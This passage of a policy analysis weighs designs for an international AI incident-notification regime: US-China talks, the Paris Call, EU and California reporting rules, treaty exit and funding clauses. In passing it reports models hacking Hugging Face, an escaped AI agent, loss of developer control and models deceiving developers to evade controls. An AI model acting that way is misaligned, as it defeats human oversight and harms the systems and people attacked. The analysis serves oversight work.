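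Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (BigGo Finance, 2026) reported that they agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI safety, and that the United States had tightened its limits on chip exports to China just before the meeting. The AI talks went ahead anyway, which is encouraging because a channel between the two countries will have to survive such disputes.

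The next day, Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). This promise covers how each country will run its own forces and does not oblige either to warn the other of anything. Nine days after the summit, neither side had explained how it would work in practice, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026).

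The two governments may have exchanged telephone numbers privately, since a crisis channel does not need publicity. But both had announced the plan in September and could easily have reported the channel's opening as a success. Two months is also a short time to set up such a channel. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed in September 1987 to create Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, which exchange official notices about weapons, and took about half a year to open them.

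### Can the governments send what they do not know?

Those nuclear centres are a common model for the AI channel. They work around the clock and carry the missile launch notices that outlasted New START. Sara Al-Sayed, a scientist at the Union of Concerned Scientists, an American advocacy group, sees advantages in copying them. In *Can the United States and China Manage AI Risks* (2026), she argues that even short messages in a fixed format would force governments to work out technical and organisational questions they could otherwise put off.

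She objects that a government knows when it is about to launch its own missile, while private companies hold the information about advanced AI. She concludes that the nuclear model is pointless unless governments also regulate the companies. "Pointless" is too strong, because Anthropic and OpenAI told the US government about the cryptographic weaknesses they found, apparently without a legal duty to do so. But she is right that a government relying on voluntary reports cannot promise another government a prompt warning, since the company may report late, as OpenAI did with the Medicare breach.

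The United States has so far relied mostly on voluntary promises. On 29 September 2026, three days after the announcement with China, Trump and leading AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments that the law firm Arnold & Porter describes in *What's In A Name?* (November 2026). Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

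None of these steps obliges anyone to report an incident to the government, let alone to another country. They could still help, because an outside auditor might find an incident that a company had missed or not disclosed. Bessent told Axios that the government's reviews of new models were voluntary too, though it reserved the right to intervene if a company went ahead despite safety concerns.

China has stricter rules for computer incidents in general. The Cyberspace Administration of China's *Measures for the Administration of National Cybersecurity Incident Reporting*, in force since November 2025, give operators of critical infrastructure one hour to report a serious incident to the authorities, and most other network operators four hours. If an AI agent broke into a Chinese hospital's network, the hospital would probably have to report the damage. The rules fit less well when a Chinese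 company's model misbehaves in a test or attacks a computer abroad, because there may be no harm to any network in China.

The channel would therefore have a different weakness on each side. The US government may not hear of an incident in time to pass it on. China's government would probably hear of many incidents quickly, but it might still be slow to tell other countries, as it was in the first weeks of COVID-19.

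### China's preference for a global body

China presents itself as a supporter of global AI governance. In July 2025 its premier, Li Qiang, proposed a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, and the government offered Shanghai as its headquarters. An action plan China published at the same time gave the United Nations a central role. Its aims included sharing information about threats and preparing for emergencies, but it set no deadline for reporting and did not list what countries would have to report.

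The proposal would give China influence over the rules and appeal to developing countries, which want access to AI as well as protection from it. The pandemic agreement, which the United States refused to join, rests on a similar bargain. The United States would probably also reject a global AI body that combined incident alerts with promises of technology and aid.

Chinese leaders have also been willing to discuss AI risks directly with the United States. Xi told Trump in September that the two countries could "together guard against the misuse or malicious use of AI". But China has not accepted a detailed international duty to report AI incidents either, and its enthusiasm for a global organisation is not evidence that it would.

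### Who promised alerts in the Paris Call?

The governments of the United States and China did not sign the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies signed on 9 November 2026. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (November 2026) reports that the signatories promised to share alerts about serious incidents and to allow outside testing "where appropriate". They set no deadlines and no common limits on risk. The companies that signed include OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, but not Google or Meta.

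The American companies' signatures matter because direct reports from them could make up for much of what other governments lose when the United States stays out. The Paris Call would achieve much less if companies reported only when it suited them, and two of the largest American developers have not signed it. A company might also hesitate to send France the details of a dangerous weakness if the US government wanted them kept secret.

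Companies have backed an international initiative before the US government did. In 2018, French president Emmanuel Macron launched an earlier Paris Call, on security in cyberspace. Microsoft, Google and Facebook backed it immediately, but the US government did not join until 2021, after Joe Biden had replaced Trump. The same could happen with AI, but a government that joins because the president has changed may leave when the president changes again.

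Two broader proposals followed within weeks. On 23 November the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, called on countries to develop within a year a global framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight, according to Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (November 2026). His term ends on 31 December 2026, so his successor will have to pursue it. Independent international oversight is very close to what Kratsios has said the United States will not accept.

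The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, proposed a "Manchester Compact" a week later. The UK Prime Minister's Office (November 2026) announced in *We need to draw a line in the sand* that Britain would use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek agreement on human oversight of AI, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. The United States and China both belong to the G20, which is an advantage. But Washington has asked the group to leave AI alone, so Britain may find it easier to win support for a narrow promise on disclosing incidents than for all four aims.

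### Does Washington refuse only multilateral duties?

The AI arrangements taken alone make the pattern look fairly neat.

| Arrangement | Form | Incident alerts? | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris summit declaration, February 2025 | Non-binding, about 60 countries | No | Refused | Signed |
| US-China channel, September 2026 | Bilateral | Yes, but no stated duty to send them | Agreed | Agreed |
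| White House accord, September 2026 | Voluntary, with companies | Not in the steps Reuters reported | Agreed | Not involved |
| Paris Call, November 2026 | Voluntary, countries and companies | Yes | Government did not sign, some companies did | Did not sign |

The United States has also rejected international texts that imposed no duties, such as the Paris declaration and the UN declaration on pandemics, and it left two voluntary groups on digital policy. A fear of being legally bound cannot explain those decisions. But it still belongs to the ITU, remains bound by the 2005 health regulations, and joined the August 2026 appeal for advance notice of missile launches.

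US decisions seem to depend more on what an arrangement covers than on how many countries take part or whether it is binding. The United States has tended to accept narrow technical arrangements that give it information or protect something it owns. It has tended to refuse texts that make broad statements about values and development, or that might give an international body a say over American companies. Kurbalija similarly describes US digital policy as selective, with continued support for bodies that serve American interests.

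This explanation does not easily account for the US absence from the Paris Call, which promises alerts and is voluntary. The United States may have objected to the outside testing, the French leadership or something else, and its absence alone does not show which. The US-China channel is also weak evidence of what Washington accepts, because agreeing to set up a channel is much easier than sending an embarrassing warning through it.

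The turn to bilateral arrangements resembles the administration's health deals with individual countries. But those deals are usually with poorer countries that need American money, so the United States can ask for health data in return. It has no comparable leverage over China, so an AI channel would have to depend on each side wanting the other's warnings, as the agreement on missile launches does. That may make the channel more durable than the health deals, provided both sides believe the warnings are honest.

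### What would other countries gain or lose?

Other countries would benefit if the channel stopped an AI accident from turning into a conflict between the two strongest AI powers, or if an early warning let China or the United States contain an agent before it spread further. George Chen, a consultant at The Asia Group, told Sedensky that the mechanism "sets a precedent that other countries may follow". If the two powers agreed on what counts as a serious incident, others could adopt their definition and avoid years of negotiation.

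But a channel between two governments gives other countries no right to a warning. Suppose, as in the earlier hypothetical calculation, that American companies cause 60 percent of all incidents and Chinese companies 25 percent, and that a government learns of 80 percent of another country's incidents if that country reports to it and 20 percent if not. If the US-China channel were the only international reporting, the United States, China and the rest of the world would learn of very different shares of the incidents that begin abroad.

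| Government | Foreign incidents it learns of without the channel | With the channel |
|---|---|---|
| China | 20% | 68% |
| United States | 20% | 58% |
| Any other country | 20% | 20% |

China gains slightly more because the United States is the larger source. The 80 percent estimate is generous for two rivals, and smaller figures would narrow the gap. Other governments would be no worse informed, but they would be further behind the two powers. The two powers would also have less reason to join a wider regime once they had the warnings they most wanted.

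The channel would miss an incident like the Medicare breach, because neither the United States nor China was the victim. Australia might have heard from the United States, its ally, if the US government had known. Britain learned of the cryptographic weaknesses from the United States. Countries without such an ally would depend on companies' goodwill, or on one of the two powers choosing to pass on what the other had told it in confidence. If the United States and China agree to keep their exchanges secret, a government willing to warn a third country might have to break that agreement to do so.

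## Which design choices would help an AI notification regime survive an exit?

It would probably help most to give the duty to report its own legal basis, as it had under the International Health Regulations (IHR) when the United States declared that it had left WHO. Other choices could make an exit slower, less harmful to the remaining members or less likely in the first place, but each has drawbacks. Direct reports from companies offer the best protection if a government leaves the regime, though current reporting laws would miss many of the incidents that other countries most need to hear about.

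### A duty that does not depend on membership

Governments could sign one agreement that requires them to report incidents and keep a contact point open, and a separate one that creates an organisation with a budget, votes and staff. A government that left the organisation over a dispute would then still have to report incidents.

The WHO record supports keeping alerts separate from membership, since outbreak alerts continued after the US exit. But the IHR do not spell out a departing member's status, so lawyers have to work it out. An AI agreement could provide in one sentence that leaving the organisation ends neither the duty to send alerts nor the right to receive them. The 1988 agreement on missile launches outlasted New START partly because it did not depend on another treaty.

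This design would allow the free riding that WHO already faces. A government could stop paying and lose only its vote, and cutting off the alerts it receives would put the paying members at risk too. The design still seems worthwhile, because other members can replace a leading AI state's dues more easily than its reports. It offers no protection against a government that withdraws from both texts.

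### A narrow duty, separate from money and response powers

A narrow duty would require only reporting and answering basic questions about each alert. The duty to report, on its own, would have avoided most US objections to the 2024 amendments. Research on environmental treaties also favours a narrow duty. *How withdrawal provisions affect multilateral environmental agreement signature preferences* (Peacock, Morin and Tremblay-Auger, 2020) examines which of 619 agreements states signed between 2004 and 2014, using a model that accounts for differences between states and between treaty subjects. Each step up a four-level scale of authority transferred to an international body was associated with about 42 percent lower odds that a state would sign. Provisions for sanctions were associated with 85 percent lower odds, and specific environmental duties with higher odds. States may therefore mind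 a clear obligation less than giving others the power to enforce it, although a correlation among environmental treaties is only indirect evidence about AI.

A narrow duty gives poorer countries less reason to join, as the dispute over the pandemic agreement's annex suggests. Governments could negotiate technical help in a separate agreement, but the countries that want it would lose the leverage of withholding consent to the reporting rules. A body without response powers also cannot help a government that receives a warning but has nobody able to act on it.

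The duty to notify should cover a broad range of events but create few powers. *Proposing A Bilateral U.S.-China Frontier AI Incident Reporting System*, an undated proposal, would have the two governments report within 48 hours if an AI system caused death or serious harm to more than one person, losses above $200,000, or a disruption of critical infrastructure lasting over an hour. Reporting would be voluntary, confidential and free of penalties. The thresholds are clear and low, but an AI agent that had escaped and not yet caused any harm would meet none of them, even though a warning would be most useful then.

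The IHR avoid this problem by requiring countries to report even a single case of smallpox. Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, propose an equivalent for AI. Their framework would trigger an immediate alert to other countries, without proof that harm had followed, if a model helped someone make a biological, chemical or nuclear weapon, if someone stole a model's weights (the numbers that make it work), or if the developer lost control of it. Of the ten incidents they tested it on, five called for international coordination, two for a lesser alert and three for no international response. The framework worked best on sudden, severe events with an obvious AI cause, and less well on harms that build up slowly, such as psychological harm to large numbers of chatbot users. A notification regime could reasonably leave out these slower harms.

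### How should later changes take effect?

An AI regime would need frequent updates, because a list of dangerous events could be out of date within a year. Each update could bind only the governments that accept it (opt-in) or, as under the IHR, all governments that do not refuse it in time (opt-out). Either rule could also let governments make reservations to part of an update.

The opt-out rule brought the 2024 health amendments into force quickly, and an opt-in rule almost certainly would not have. But its short deadline led several supporters to reject the amendments, and the rule gave critics their best argument about sovereignty.

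A sensible compromise would treat technical updates and new duties differently. Additions to the list of reportable events could bind every government that did not object within, say, six months, while any new duty would need each government's active consent. The Chemical Weapons Convention makes a similar distinction by making technical changes easier to approve than amendments, as Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) note in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Governments could also be allowed to refuse a single addition simply by giving notice, so that a government that disliked one item could stay bound by the rest.

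Flexibility of this sort seems to attract members. In the environmental data, each step up a scale that counted reservations, exceptions and the possibility of amendment doubled the odds that a state would sign. But this flexibility would leave governments with different lists of reportable events, and a contact point receiving an urgent message might have to check what the sender had agreed to report. Governments would also argue over which changes were technical. For example, lowering the threshold from a successful attack on a hospital to an attempted one would change only a few words but might multiply the number of reports.

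Scher and colleagues choose a much stricter rule for their draft treaty. An executive council, at first made up of the United States and China, could amend the treaty by consensus, and the amendment would take effect for every other party. This would be fast, but countries such as Brazil or India would have to accept in advance whatever the two powers later agreed. That is hard to imagine after governments defended their right to refuse even modest changes to the health rules.

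### How hard should it be to leave?

An easy exit can make states more willing to join a treaty, as Koremenos and Nau (2010) argue in *Exit, No Exit*. A government does not know how a treaty will turn out or who will be in power in ten years, so a way out limits its risk. Helfer's *Flexibility in International Agreements* compares exit clauses to insurance policies and adds that they may let governments agree to more demanding duties. But members can also threaten to leave whenever the rules become inconvenient, and others who expect this have less reason to invest in the treaty.

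Helfer also reports that Koremenos and Nau compared exit clauses and found that treaties tend to have longer notice periods when each member is tempted to cheat while benefiting from the others' cooperation. AI incident reporting creates that temptation, because every government would like to hear about accidents abroad without disclosing its own.

The environmental data partly contradict the idea that easier exits attract members. Between 2004 and 2014, agreements that required less than a year's notice of withdrawal had about 84 percent lower odds of gaining a signature than those that required exactly a year. Agreements that required more than a year had over ten times the odds of those that required exactly a year. States may have valued the assurance that others could not leave suddenly. But only about 2 percent of the agreements required more than a year, and in the data for 1994 to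 2004 these longer periods were associated with fewer signatures. The finding that states prefer terms they have accepted before is more dependable, and it favours the common one-year notice period.

Two drafts for AI treaties differ on the right length.

| | Scher and colleagues | Finke |
|---|---|---|
| What the treaty limits | The computing power used to train AI, and some research | The computing power used to train AI |
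| Notice | 12 months | 4 months |
| Permitted reason | Extraordinary events that endanger the country's supreme interests | Extraordinary events |
| Duties while leaving | Help others confirm that the country will be unable to build dangerous AI | None proposed |
| After leaving | Still open to action by other countries to stop dangerous AI | Not addressed |

Under the draft by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a departing country would have to give up or disable its large clusters of AI chips during the notice year. If the country later tried to build superintelligence, others could respond with sanctions, sabotage or, as a last resort, military strikes.

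Finke argues that if a country outside the treaty obtained enough chips to catch up and began building a data centre, members would need to be free of the treaty's limits by the time the centre opened. The fastest construction of such a centre so far took about four months. A notice period of that length would be fairly short but not unusual, as he places it at the 28th percentile of notice periods in 86 international agreements. If no outsider could catch up, he would include no right to withdraw.

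Both drafts concern limits on AI development, so a reporting duty may reasonably need a different notice period. Finke's argument for a quick exit is much weaker here, because having to report accidents for another eight months would not stop a country from building a data centre. The other draft's penalties would be far out of proportion to a missed report. A year's notice seems suitable, because it would give other governments time to improve their own monitoring and might outlast the government that gave notice.

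A mandatory delay can postpone an exit, but it can't ensure that a government keeps cooperating until it leaves. The Paris Agreement on climate change barred exits for three years and then required a year's notice, so the first US departure took effect only in November 2020 and lasted 107 days. The US also reversed its first attempt to leave WHO before the required year's notice ended, but the notice period did not keep US money and staff in place during the second attempt. An AI notification agreement should therefore state that every duty continues in full until withdrawal takes effect, although nobody could force a government to comply.

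Some duties could also continue after a state leaves. According to Helfer, many investment treaties protect existing investments for 10 to 20 years after the treaty ends, and a state that leaves a humanitarian law treaty during a war may remain bound until the war is over. Similarly, a government that leaves an AI regime could remain bound to report incidents that began before it left, or that involved models its companies had built by then. This would stop a government from avoiding an embarrassing report by leaving.

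A payment condition is less promising. Congress attached one to US membership of WHO in 1948, but it led to a legal argument and no payment. If an AI body wants departing members to pay for their final year, it could collect each year's dues twelve months in advance. Governments that already pay late would probably resist. The body would also have to keep this rule separate from the duty to report, so that members could not use a debt as an excuse for not reporting.

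Strict exit terms may deter the states whose participation matters most. *Power, Exit Costs, and Renegotiation in International Law* argues that a rising power will often demand either a larger share of the benefits or an easier way out before it joins. China could ask for both. An escape clause, which lets a member suspend a duty temporarily without leaving, could reassure both China and the United States. For example, a government could delay reporting the technical details of an incident for 30 days on national security grounds, provided it still sent a basic alert on time.

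Helfer reports that under human rights treaties, the countries most likely to use escape clauses are stable democracies where courts and voters can hold leaders to account. Governments without those constraints have less need of a legal excuse because they can simply break the rule. An escape clause might therefore help keep the United States inside a regime but do little to make China's reports more honest.

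### Funding that no single state can collapse

A funding cap limits how much of a body's budget any one government may provide. Suppose an AI alert office costs $30 million a year and holds $6 million in reserve. If its largest contributor leaves, the reserve can replace the lost money for two years if that government paid 10 percent of the budget, but for less than ten months if it paid 25 percent.

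WHO had no such protection when the United States stopped paying. A cap on dues alone would not have prevented the cuts that followed, because about five-sixths of the annual US payments listed by the Department of Health and Human Services were voluntary. The cap would have to cover all funding for urgent work, such as staffing the contact line at night. Large gifts could still fund training or research, which the office could suspend without missing an alert.

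No reserve fund could quickly replace the specialists whom US agencies had lent to WHO. An AI office would be tempted to borrow experts from the United States, because so many work there. Employing its essential staff directly would be safer, though the office probably could not match the salaries AI companies pay.

With a cap, other governments must pay more or accept a smaller office. A cap may also weaken the interest of a large country that is used to getting influence for its money. Charging AI companies a fee would spread the cost more widely, but the office would then depend on the companies whose incidents it was meant to hear about. Keeping the duty narrow protects the budget better, since relaying alerts costs far less than WHO's work fighting disease.

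### Can companies and states report when a government will not?

Companies can supply some of the reports that an absent government would have sent. In the earlier calculation, direct reports from American companies restored most of the coverage that other governments lost when the United States stayed out. Laws in the European Union and several US states already require companies to report AI incidents, though not to foreign governments in general.

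The EU AI Act requires providers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the European AI Office "without undue delay". *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) lists what the Act counts as a serious incident: death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of EU rules on fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment.

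A voluntary code of practice adds fixed deadlines, and companies can follow it to show that they comply with the Act. According to *Global AI Governance Overview* (2025), a report under the code describes the chain of events, the model involved, the harm and its victims, the root cause, and the company's response. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) notes that reporting does not count as an admission of wrongdoing.

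California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. According to the text published by Counsel Stack, a report includes the date, a short plain description, the reason the incident qualifies, and whether it arose from the company's internal use of a model. Internal use matters because it led to some of the incidents of 2026. Large developers must also send the office confidential summaries of any catastrophic risk they find from internal use, according to the law firm Sidley.

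| Rule | Event | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice | Serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| EU code of practice | Serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days |
| EU code of practice | Death | 10 days |
| EU code of practice | Serious harm to health, property or the environment | 15 days |
| California's SB 53 | Imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours |
| California's SB 53 | Other critical safety incidents | 15 days |
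| New York's RAISE Act | Safety incidents | 72 hours |

Most of these rules apply only after harm has occurred. Gomez and colleagues found that under SB 53, even the theft of a model's weights must be reported only if it leads to death, injury or property damage. The only trigger they found that doesn't require confirmed harm is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls. The EU definition also requires harm in nearly every case.

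The gap showed within months, when SB 53 did not cover the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's models (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). The Medicare breach in Australia would probably not have qualified either, because it exposed aggregated statistics and injured nobody. In August OpenAI, which had opposed the law, asked California to strengthen it (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). In November California announced next steps towards mandatory safety standards (Governor of California, 2026, *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*).

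### May these reports cross borders?

The EU's AI Act applies to foreign companies that sell their models in the EU, so an American developer that does so has to report to the AI Office whether or not the United States joins any international regime. The AI Office is part of the European Commission, which acts for 27 countries. This duty to report is probably the strongest protection now available against a US exit, but it gives Australia, Brazil and other countries outside the EU no right to see what the AI Office receives.

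California's reports can be shared less widely. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) lists the state's legislature, governor and agencies and the federal government as permitted recipients, but no foreign government. The public cannot obtain the reports through California's public records law, partly because they may contain trade secrets or details useful to attackers.

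This secrecy restricts the state more than the company, which could send the same facts abroad itself, as OpenAI eventually did with Australia. A simple amendment would let California forward a short alert, without trade secrets, to the contact point of any country at risk. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) lists New York and Illinois as the other states with frontier AI laws, so the three could adopt the same form.

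US states could not fully replace the federal government in an AI notification regime, just as they could not in WHO's outbreak network. The US Constitution bars them from signing treaties, so an AI arrangement with California would have to be voluntary. Congress could override the state laws the arrangement relied on, though Zhang and colleagues note that a president generally cannot do so by executive order. The federal government could also restrict what companies tell foreigners about a dangerous discovery.

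Company reporting would do less to make up for a Chinese exit. China's guidance on AI emergencies sets out four levels of severity, and Chinese companies must report incidents to the authorities. But a company would take a serious risk by warning a foreign government without permission. European law might still apply to Chinese models on sale in the EU, but not to a model that a Shanghai laboratory was testing privately.

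### Who must join before the rules take effect?

A minimum-participation clause keeps a treaty from taking effect until enough states have joined. It can require a certain number of states, specific states, or states that together account for a given share of the problem. The clause reassures early members that they will not carry the burden alone.

Requiring the leading AI states, by name, to ratify an AI notification regime before it takes effect would be dangerous, because the United States or China could then block it by not ratifying. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which opened for signature in 1996, cannot enter into force until 44 named states ratify it. The United States and China have not, and the treaty is still not in force.

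A percentage threshold also needs to be set carefully. The Kyoto Protocol on climate change could take effect only after 55 parties had joined, including rich countries that produced at least 55 percent of all rich countries' 1990 emissions. It took effect in 2005 without the United States, but it needed Russia to join, which gave Russia considerable bargaining power. If American companies cause 60 percent of AI incidents, as in the earlier hypothetical calculation, any threshold above 40 percent of incidents would give the United States a veto.

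If the regime needed only a few states to start, perhaps 15 or 20, it could begin without either power. The most sensitive duty could take effect later. For example, members might send short alerts from the start but exchange technical details only after at least one leading AI state had agreed to do the same. The early system would work, but it would cover few of the most serious incidents, and its members might lose patience with it.

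### Three designs compared

A universal treaty body would work much like WHO and the IHR, with every government reporting to a central office that alerts the others. A two-power channel would carry reports between the United States and China, which would each relay them to other countries. A coalition without the leading AI states would share its members' reports and collect what it could from foreign companies.

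The table shows the share of all incidents that a government other than the United States or China would learn of under each design, if a country's duty to report ended when it left. It uses the earlier coverage calculation, which assumes that American companies cause 60 percent of incidents and Chinese companies 25 percent.

| Design | Everyone reports honestly | After a US exit | After a Chinese exit | The US stays but is silent | China stays but is silent |
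|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Universal treaty body | 80% | 44% | 65% | 44% | 65% |
| Two-power channel with relay | 71% | 20% | 20% | 35% | 56% |
| Coalition without either power | 29% | 29% | 29% | 29% | 29% |
| The same coalition, with reports from American companies | 53% | 53% | 53% | 53% | 53% |

The universal body does best in most columns, and even after a US exit it would have more than the basic coalition ever has. But it may never be created. The United States has rejected centralised control of AI, and a body with nearly 200 members would face many of the disputes over money and access that have held up the pandemic agreement. Keeping the duty to report separate from membership would help, because a government could then leave the body without the regime's figures falling to the lower ones.

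The two-power channel performs almost as well while both countries cooperate, because they are the source of most incidents. But a two-party agreement ends when either party leaves, so coverage would fall to what other governments could discover themselves. The remaining power could keep warning other countries, which would raise coverage to 35 percent if that power were China and 56 percent if it were the United States. However, it would have less reason to do so once it received nothing from its rival.

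The regime would also need an explicit rule on relaying alerts to other countries. Intelligence-sharing arrangements commonly forbid recipients to pass information on without the sender's permission, and a confidential channel between rivals would probably have the same default. For basic alerts, the two governments could instead allow each other to forward the fact of an incident and the recommended defence unless the sender objected within a few hours. Both would still control what smaller countries heard, and each might be tempted to warn its allies first.

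The coalition never had a leading AI state to lose, but it could lose the companies. If American developers stopped reporting, or their government forbade them to report, coverage would drop from 53 to 29 percent. The coalition's likely members are also poorly prepared. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) examined 105 entries on serious incident reporting, found a rule or recommendation in only 27, and confirmed that there was none in the other 78. Australia and the United Kingdom each had more than 40 provisions on AI governance in general, but only two on reporting incidents.

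The coalition could make better national systems a condition of joining. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), the World Internet Conference's comparison of countries, provides six criteria the coalition could use: an official reporting channel, a legal duty to report, rules that include near misses, formal arrangements for sharing reports, published records of how the country handled them, and an official response to incidents already in public databases. Requiring all six at once would exclude most countries, so the coalition would do better to start with a channel and a legal duty.

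Under any of these designs, a member that stays but does not report incidents would be harder to handle than one that leaves. In the universal body, both reduce coverage by the same amount, but an exit is public, so other governments know they must look for incidents themselves. Other governments had no such signal from China in January 2020.

No exit clause can solve this, so the regime would need other sources of information. Like WHO, it could ask governments to verify unofficial reports. Scher and colleagues propose that an accused government acknowledge a concern within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. They also propose protecting whistleblowers and offering them asylum. An AI body could adopt the deadlines without any power to inspect, and announce when a government had failed to answer. The governments that refused to let WHO publish outbreak information without their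 approval might also reject such announcements.

Company reports would provide a second check. If an American developer told the EU about an incident and the US government said nothing through the official channel, the EU would see the discrepancy. China has fewer independent sources, so its silence would be harder to detect under all three designs.

The coalition is the easiest design to start because it doesn't need consent from the United States or China, and it can grow. It could adopt a separate reporting duty that either country could accept without joining anything else, and in the meantime receive alerts relayed from the existing US-China channel. Scher and colleagues sketch the opposite path, which starts with a bilateral channel and leads to standard forms that other countries can copy. Both paths could proceed at once if the forms matched, so agreeing on a common alert format would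 be a useful and fairly uncontroversial first step.
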